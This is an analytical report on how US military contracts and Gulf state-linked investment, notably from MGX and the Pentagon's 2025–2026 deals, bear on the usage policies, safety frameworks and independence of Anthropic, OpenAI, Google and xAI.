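# How military contracts and sovereign-fund investment affect the safety commitments of frontier AI developers

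## Which companies, which governments and what kinds of tie

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Four American companies matter most here: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All four signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in 2025, though in March 2026 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also taken money from investors that Gulf governments own or steer. All four companies have made public promises about how they will build, test, secure and restrict their models. Critics suspect that the money weakens these promises. Defenders answer that a careful company does more good by taking part in defence work and large funding rounds than by staying out.

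In this report, a state tie is any relationship through which a government or state-owned fund pays a developer or gains access to it or leverage over it. The term is broad because these relationships differ considerably in what they let a government do.

### The state bodies

The largest government customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration calls the Department of War. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys AI for the whole department. The Pentagon was using frontier AI before it signed its best-known contracts with developers. It began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a federal appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

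On the investment side, the most important company is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI and holds shares in several frontier developers. Abu Dhabi is the richest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The idea for MGX dates from 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). A council that the UAE's president had set up two months earlier announced the company on 11 March 2024. The official statement, the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the founding partners as Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company.

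MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. When MGX was founded, The Edge Malaysia reported that Abu Dhabi's government would provide its initial capital, that Mubadala's chief executive would be vice chairman, and that the board would include G42's chief executive and the vice chairman of the UAE central bank.

It is less clear whether MGX still counts as a sovereign fund. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that it raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. That makes it look more like an asset manager that invests outside money alongside Abu Dhabi's own. "State-linked" is the safer description, though the outside money has not changed who chairs MGX.

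The Qatar Investment Authority's tie to its government is plainer. Its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, which compares the fund with a voluntary code for sovereign funds, describes it as a governmental authority with its own legal personality and an independent budget. It reports to the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investments, which is chaired by the Amir, Qatar's head of state. A 2026 decree named a new board that includes the finance minister, the minister of state for energy and the minister of commerce (Doha News, 2026). The fund is legally separate, but I doubt that puts it at much distance from the government when three ministers sit on its board and the head of state chairs the council above it.

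Saudi Arabia invests mainly through its Public Investment Fund, which has a smaller role here than the funds of Abu Dhabi and Qatar. But the Gulf funds sometimes act together. The National (2026) reported that the Saudi and Qatari funds and L'imad, a newer Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, joined one consortium bidding for the film and television company Warner Bros Discovery.

### Four kinds of tie

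The simplest kind of tie is a service contract, in which the government pays a developer for models, engineers or advice but gets no shares or votes in the company. Like any big customer, the government can ask for different terms or take its business elsewhere, and it can also use any legal powers it has as a state. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four developers are the standard example.

Such a tie can also be indirect, through another company. The Pentagon cleared Microsoft's cloud versions of OpenAI's models for use at the highest classification level months before it gave OpenAI its own contract, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A list of a developer's direct contracts will therefore understate how widely its models are available to governments.

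A shareholder puts in capital and owns part of the company. According to Dina, MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Bloomberg Government reported that MGX was among the lead investors in Anthropic's funding round of February 2026. A shareholder's powers depend on the rights attached to its shares, so an investor may have a great deal of money in a company and no legal power to block its decisions.

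Data-centre partnerships provide the buildings, chips and electricity that models run on. MGX, for example, has joined Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the American asset manager BlackRock in a $30 billion investment vehicle for data centres. A developer can come to rely on such capacity without selling shares to its funders. Whoever runs the site also has physical custody of the machines, which raises security questions that a shareholding alone does not.

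The last kind is state ownership through a defence or intelligence investment arm, that is, an office inside the security services that takes stakes in companies. The Pentagon has one, the Office of Strategic Capital. In November 2025 it lent $620 million to Vulcan Elements, a startup that makes rare-earth magnets, and the Pentagon received warrants in the company as part of the deal, according to the Washington Examiner's *List* of such interventions. (A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now.)

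No defence body is publicly known to own part of a frontier developer in this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, the fullest public tracker, lists thirty deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, in which the US government took shares or something similar. The Department of Defense took part in seven. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) describes holdings in the chipmaker Intel, the rare-earth miner MP Materials, U.S. Steel and a group of quantum-computing firms. None of these companies is a frontier developer, and the largest holding by far, nearly a tenth of Intel, belongs to the Department of Commerce.

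The public record of government stakes may be incomplete. Roytburg found no consolidated official ledger of them, private companies do not have to disclose them in public securities filings, and the tracker relies on open sources. Still, a Pentagon stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would be hard to keep secret, given how much attention a mere proposal for a government stake drew. In July 2026 Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested other AI companies do likewise. The proposal concerned the government as a whole and gave the military no special role.

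"Military investment" in frontier AI mostly means purchasing. The Pentagon is a customer, and the states that own shares in developers are in the Gulf. The closest example of a security official with influence over a developer's shares is Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, an investment company that is not part of a defence ministry.

### The 2025 Pentagon agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as recipients of awards with a ceiling of $200 million each. OpenAI had received a similar contract in June. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, so the often-quoted $800 million total is a limit rather than the amount paid. The awards' stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems in which a model carries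 out a series of steps on its own, for "a variety of mission areas".

The contracts are more detailed than the announcement, even with heavy redactions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to what the documents call warfighting. OpenAI's agreement ran for two years, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

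All four contracts also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could brief the developers on missions, threats and its own plans for AI. The developers would comment on Pentagon strategy, report on how their models performed, join tabletop exercises (simulated crises played out in a meeting room) and forecast the dangers of future models. According to the contracts, the department wanted these forecasts so that it would not be surprised by what the next generation of models could do.

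Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to this last item. She told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that the public would do better to rely on independent assessment. Her objection is reasonable, but the Pentagon's wish is also understandable, since only the developer has seen an unreleased model. The papers list what the companies promised to deliver, and they establish that these were working partnerships, closer than a software licence. They don't show how candid the forecasts were or whether anyone at the Pentagon acted on them.

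In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to expand the agreements by moving the prototypes onto classified networks. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the account of the appeals court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Such a designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all defence work. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed follow-up deals.

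### Some terms

A classified network is a government computer system that is separated from the public internet and restricted to people with a security clearance. A model on such a network has to run on machines approved for secret material, and the developer's ordinary staff cannot monitor it as they can a public chatbot.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Adjusting them during training until the model performs well is very expensive, but copying them afterwards costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. Theft of the weights is therefore the central worry in a developer's security planning.

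A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a developer's model. OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google lifted a comparable ban that covered surveillance and technologies meant to injure people. A usage policy binds customers only as far as their contracts include it, and a large customer can negotiate an exception.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises to have in place. For instance, a developer might commit not to release a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon unless it has stronger filters and tighter protection of the weights. Unlike a usage policy, which restricts customers, a framework restricts the developer itself. A military contract can conflict directly with a usage policy, because both deal with permitted uses. Any effect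 on a framework would be less direct, for example through pressure to deliver a new model sooner.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

State ties might affect a developer in three ways, and an argument about one of them often slides into another.

Safety commitments are the company's stated promises about how it will build, test, secure, release or restrict its models. A commitment can change on paper, when the company rewrites it, or in practice, when the company stops following it. Security practice is how the company keeps weights, secrets and systems from unauthorised people, such as by controlling who may enter the building, limiting which machines hold the weights and vetting staff. Independence is the company's ability to refuse a government or an investor, or to criticise one in public, and withstand the consequences.

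A company's safety commitments can change without its independence changing in the same way. Classified work might push a company to guard its weights better while making it more dependent on one customer. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, but staying independent meant losing the customer, which was a serious loss. A foreign fund with no votes might leave every published promise untouched and still make executives careful about what they say of that fund's government. If a company's safety framework did not change after an investment, that is useful evidence about its commitments but almost no evidence about its independence.

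### Main events, 2024 to 2026

- Early 2024: OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses.
- 11 March 2024: Abu Dhabi announces the creation of MGX.
- During 2024: The Pentagon begins using Claude.
- Early 2025: Google drops its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.
- June 2025: OpenAI receives a Pentagon contract for AI prototypes.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.
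- January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- February 2026: MGX co-leads a funding round for Anthropic.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic refuses the lawful-use clause.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI amends its contract to cover classified networks.
- 27 February and 3 March 2026: President Trump and Hegseth designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and order federal agencies to drop its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
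- 26 March 2026: Judge Rita Lin of that court rules for Anthropic at an early stage, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes.
- 8 April 2026: The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a designation made under a separate law.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon has classified-use contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, per Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026).
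- June 2026: News emerges that MGX has raised nearly $50 billion, much of it from outside Abu Dhabi.
- 2 July 2026: The press reports OpenAI's talks about giving the US government a 5% stake.
- 27 August 2026: Judge Lin sets aside the designation before her court, a ruling that Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises.
- 25 September 2026: The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
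- October 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.
- 20 November 2026: With the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take it up.

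## What a safety commitment is, and what would show that a tie changed it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a published promise since the start of 2024, and all three had defence work at the time or wanted it. The timing suggests a causal link but doesn't establish one, because companies revise these documents for many reasons, and the documents differ widely in what they cover and how firmly they bind the company.

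### What commitments cover

A usage policy sets limits on use, such as a ban on developing weapons, while a safety framework sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous answers, access controls and tighter security.

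Security standards set how hard the model weights should be to steal. Anthropic refers to a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which the fourth level would protect weights against state-level attackers. Governance and disclosure commitments specify who makes decisions inside the company and what outsiders learn. For instance, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to provide a way for staff to report breaches anonymously.

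More classified work could make a developer's public risk reports less complete, even if its safety policy stays the same. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to redact parts of a risk report to comply with "national security restrictions, or contractual obligations with third parties". Outside reviewers may see a fuller version, but they can't publish national-security matters either.

### How firmly they bind

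| Force | Who can change it | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The company, at any time | Perhaps nobody outside it |
| Revisable policy | The company's executives or board | Anyone who compares the old and new texts |
| Contract | Both parties together | The parties, and the public only after a leak, a lawsuit or a voluntary release |
| Law | A legislature | Everyone for the text, regulators for compliance |

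The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a statement of intent. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

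Most safety commitments are policies that developers can revise, some more easily than others. OpenAI rewrote its usage policy in January 2024 without announcing the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

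This is a real procedure, but the board needs no outside permission, and the policy changes often. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows four more versions between the major rewrite of February 2026 and July. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework, so that review should include any large defence deal.

Contracts are firmer because neither side can change one alone, but they are harder for outsiders to see. They can loosen safety commitments as well as tighten them, since a contract may exempt one customer from a rule that applies to everyone else.

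### Legal duties and military exemptions

California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). The law also covers safety incidents and protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), and the state's Attorney General can enforce it with civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

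The law largely lets each company decide how strong its framework is, so a developer that keeps modest promises is in a better position under the law than one that breaks ambitious ones. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This at least gives outsiders a dated, official explanation that they can check against other evidence.

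SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Selling a model to the military doesn't exempt a developer from having a framework, but the framework need not cover a federal agency's lawful use of the model.

The EU AI Act has a broader exemption, which covers AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model sold to European businesses stays under the Act even if an army also uses it. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

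The Act's code of practice spells out these duties for companies that choose to sign it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to the code's safety and security chapter, which calls for reports broadly like the ones Anthropic now publishes.

None of these rules forbids a developer from selling to a military or dropping a usage limit. Anthropic covers its statutory duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy in 2026 without changing those duties.

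### Five ways a commitment can change

The plainest change is repeal, in which the company deletes the promise. An exemption keeps the promise for everybody except one customer or class of customers. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work. A change like that does not have to appear in a public policy.

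A developer reinterprets a commitment when it keeps the commitment's name but changes what it covers. In May 2025, the month it activated the protections it calls ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) called this "a minor revision" in its log of the policy's versions.

Non-enforcement is much harder to spot, because the commitment's wording stays the same while the company stops following it, or never followed it. Anthropic's log includes some lapses from the policy's first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. These lapses were small, and outsiders know of them only because the company published them.

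The list should also include changes that strengthen commitments, because a test that looks only for weakening will miss them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced new limits on using Claude to find ways of breaking widely used encryption. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's.

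### A test of causation

Suppose a developer signs a defence contract and drops a safety commitment. The contract can have caused the change only if the contract, or at least the prospect of it, came first. A company that wants a contract may remove obstacles in advance, so a policy change made a year before the first payment can still result from hoping for the money. But timing alone is weak evidence, because frontier developers do so much at once that almost any revision will fall close to some deal.

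A company's stated reasons for changing a commitment are also evidence. Companies choose these reasons with an audience in mind, so one that embarrasses the company or supports its critics' case deserves more weight than one that makes it look good.

Internal documents are better evidence than either, especially drafts, minutes and emails written before any controversy. Outsiders have almost none of these for the revisions below.

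The remaining check is whether rivals without the tie made the same change at about the same time. If they did, something else probably caused all the changes. But there are only a few frontier developers, and by July 2025 all four of the American ones discussed here had Pentagon agreements, so there is no clean comparison group. The best alternative is to look at which companies changed their commitments first and what ties they had at the time.

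### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) found that the new version had a rule not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with weapons still given as an example. OpenAI had repealed its general ban on military use but kept a narrower ban that covered weapons.

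OpenAI at first said it rewrote the page to make it clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, then told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement that Verdict printed, OpenAI added that it was "already working with DARPA", and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

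The tie came before the change, the company named it, and the old wording conflicted with it. Outsiders rarely get evidence closer to an admission. Google, a rival, kept its weapons pledge for another thirteen months, which weakly suggests that the tie, rather than pressure on the whole industry, led to the January 2024 change.

Still, OpenAI admitted to less than its critics tend to infer. The project it named was defensive software work. Its Pentagon contract for AI prototypes came seventeen months after the rewrite, and no public document connects the two.

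It is also unclear how much changed in practice. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Some military staff already seemed to be using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork, and Microsoft, a major defence contractor and OpenAI investor, was reselling OpenAI's tools. If OpenAI had never enforced the ban, deleting it mainly removed a basis for criticism.

Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the wording still mattered. She told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out military use, whereas the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Plenty of military activity is lawful, so a developer that prohibits only unlawful uses gives up most of its say over how a military uses its models.

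### Google, from Project Maven to February 2025

Google's military work at first led it to strengthen its safety commitments, because employees objected to the work. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google declined to renew the contract and then pledged not to use AI in weaponry (Fortune, 2026). Its published principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", along with surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

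In February 2025 Google removed that list. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change by pointing to global competition over AI, in which they thought democracies should lead.

The Pentagon award followed five months later. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". This sequence is consistent with Google clearing the way for defence work, but also with Google having stopped believing in the pledge, particularly once OpenAI had dropped its own ban. Google's stated reason fits both explanations, because a wish to see democracies win is also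 a reason to sell to their armed forces. The prospect of defence business probably played some part, but the evidence is much weaker than for OpenAI, which named its project.

The staff were also in a weaker position than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google later closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had reduced workers' leverage. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, but management went ahead anyway. Google dropped the pledge perhaps partly because the people who had won it could no longer defend it.

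### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it could tailor its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to permit lawful foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations, and did not change the general policy for other users.

There is little doubt about the cause of this exception. A company writes an exception for government customers because it has, or wants, such customers. The Axios report on lifted guardrails indicates that rivals with the same tie made comparable arrangements.

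How far the exceptions went is much less certain. By February 2026 the company was refusing to give up two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, which is a shorter list than the one from June 2024. Either the exceptions had widened or the Pentagon did not object to the other prohibitions. Any widening would have happened in contracts, so it would not have been visible in the public policy.

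### The February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic presented its old framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures that kept the risks acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally", and they now include RAND's fourth security level.

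Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They were unhappy about the change at first but viewed it more favourably after a closer reading. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and it had added the regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. They still worried that the company would be evaluating its own performance.

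Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

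The timing looks terrible because, in the same week, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to loosen the company's limits on military use or lose its Pentagon contract. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* stressed that Anthropic dropped its central promise the day news of the ultimatum broke. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* quoted a source familiar with the matter who called the rewrite "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks. An anonymous denial is weak evidence by itself, since Anthropic would have wanted people to believe it whether or not it was true.

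The dates before that week are better evidence for the company's account. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had been pushing for the change since February 2025, before the Pentagon award and long before the dispute. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that one goal in the new roadmap is dated 19 February 2026, five days before the rewrite came out. The dispute could still have played a part, because Axios had reported on 15 February that the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off, and Hegseth's order on lawful use dated from January. But a policy of this length takes time to draft, review and get through a board.

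When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it gave three reasons: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. These explanations are easier to believe because they are unflattering to Anthropic, which was conceding that competition had led it to give up a promise on which it had built much of its reputation.

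The old policy was also about to demand more of Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and this duty. As Williams and Freund describe, a developer has a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous when the admission triggers very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic would have faced this problem even if it had no military customers.

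OpenAI, a rival, had made a similar change in April 2025, when it added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. At the time, OpenAI had no public dispute with the Pentagon, and its Pentagon contract for AI prototypes was still two months away.

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop its two usage prohibitions, which were not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The rewrite of the policy left them unchanged, and two days later Anthropic refused to drop them. It would be odd for a company giving in to the Pentagon to surrender a promise the Pentagon had not asked about and keep the two it wanted dropped. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also attributed the rewrite to Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than to military pressure, in an interview summarised in SouthGATV's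 *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

The timing is equally consistent with influence from Abu Dhabi, whose fund MGX co-led a funding round for Anthropic in the same month. No public evidence connects the fund to the rewrite either.

Competition and the approaching thresholds most likely drove the change, and the Pentagon dispute probably affected the publication date at most. In its own explanation, Anthropic mentioned government only to say that legislators had declined to regulate. That kind of pressure would also have affected a developer with no defence contracts.

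Internal records could overturn this reading. The board had to approve the new text, so minutes and dated drafts presumably exist. If they showed that executives had offered the rewrite to officials as a goodwill gesture, or had rushed it out because of the ultimatum, the Pentagon would count as at least a partial cause.

Dropping the pledge did not settle how Anthropic would behave, either. The company has kept publishing the reports it promised in exchange, including its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In an April amendment, it made explicit that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outsiders could have measured such a pause against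 a written promise nine months earlier, but they now have to rely on Anthropic's judgement about when to start and end one.

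## Use for any lawful purpose, or limits set by the supplier

Anthropic's two prohibitions on military use are supplier limits, meaning restrictions that a developer sets on uses the law might permit. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the lawful-use clause in its AI contracts to remove such limits.

When the law plainly forbids something, such as killing prisoners, it makes no difference whether a contract has a lawful-use clause or limits set by the supplier. The choice matters when the law is silent, because a lawful-use clause permits whatever the law does not forbid. It also matters when lawyers disagree about what the law allows. Under a lawful-use clause, the government's own lawyers decide first, often in secret, and a developer that reads the law differently may never hear of the decision. What a lawful-use clause permits also changes whenever the law does, including through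 changes to military policy that the Secretary can make alone, whereas a supplier limit stays in force until both parties agree to amend it.

### From a Pentagon memo to the rest of the government

Hegseth gave the order in the Pentagon's AI strategy, one of three memoranda that the department issued on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reproduces the passage, in which Hegseth first rejects models with ideological "tuning". He treated usage policies and politically slanted answers as the same sort of problem, in which a supplier's values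 interfere with the customer's work.

Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI now has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. A legal commentary on the strategy, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the clause moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. This shift is more worrying because the same strategy lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive.

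On 5 June President Trump extended the principle beyond the Pentagon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the intelligence agencies and to any other agency that runs national security systems. It orders agencies to ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that their people depend on. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use", and a developer that permitted every lawful use but kept the technical means to cut off service would not meet this requirement.

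Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, even if they are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense pointed out that a waiver would be suitable for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using.

In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a clause for all contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting terms from the vendor.

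Industry objected, and GSA dropped that licence from its June revision. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft limits the government to the purposes defined in each contract and to the product's commercially available features. The June text is only a proposal, and comments on it were due in early August. But it suggests that the lawful-use clause so far applies only to national-security contracts, and that suppliers can get it withdrawn if enough of them object.

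### What is known of the four contracts

Only OpenAI has published working contract language, and it chose which passages to release. It published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, the day after the deal, and added wording on 2 March.

Anthropic has described its two exceptions but has not published the clauses that contained them. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the company enforced the exceptions through both contract terms and safeguards in the model.

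Nobody has published the text of Google's April amendment. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) relays its wording from a report in The Information, a technology news site. An anonymous source also confirmed the lawful-use term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*). A Google spokesperson and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, both spoke about the deal on the record, so its existence is not in doubt.

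Least is known about xAI. It had signed an agreement by late February, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, confirms that the agreement covers classified work. In May, xAI's parent, SpaceX, and seven other companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

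| Developer | General permission | Known limits | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government work outside two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans, no fully autonomous weapons | The company's public statements |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Extracts that OpenAI published |
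| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Both sides agree that the model should not serve mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, at least without suitable human oversight | Press reports, relayed by eWeek |
| xAI | "Lawful operational use" | None publicly known | The Pentagon's description of the May deals |

The Pentagon has done little to fill these gaps. In July, the Office of Senator Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Any comparison of the four therefore relies on extracts chosen by OpenAI and second-hand accounts of the other three, and seeing a full text could change the results below.

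### Bought location data on US residents

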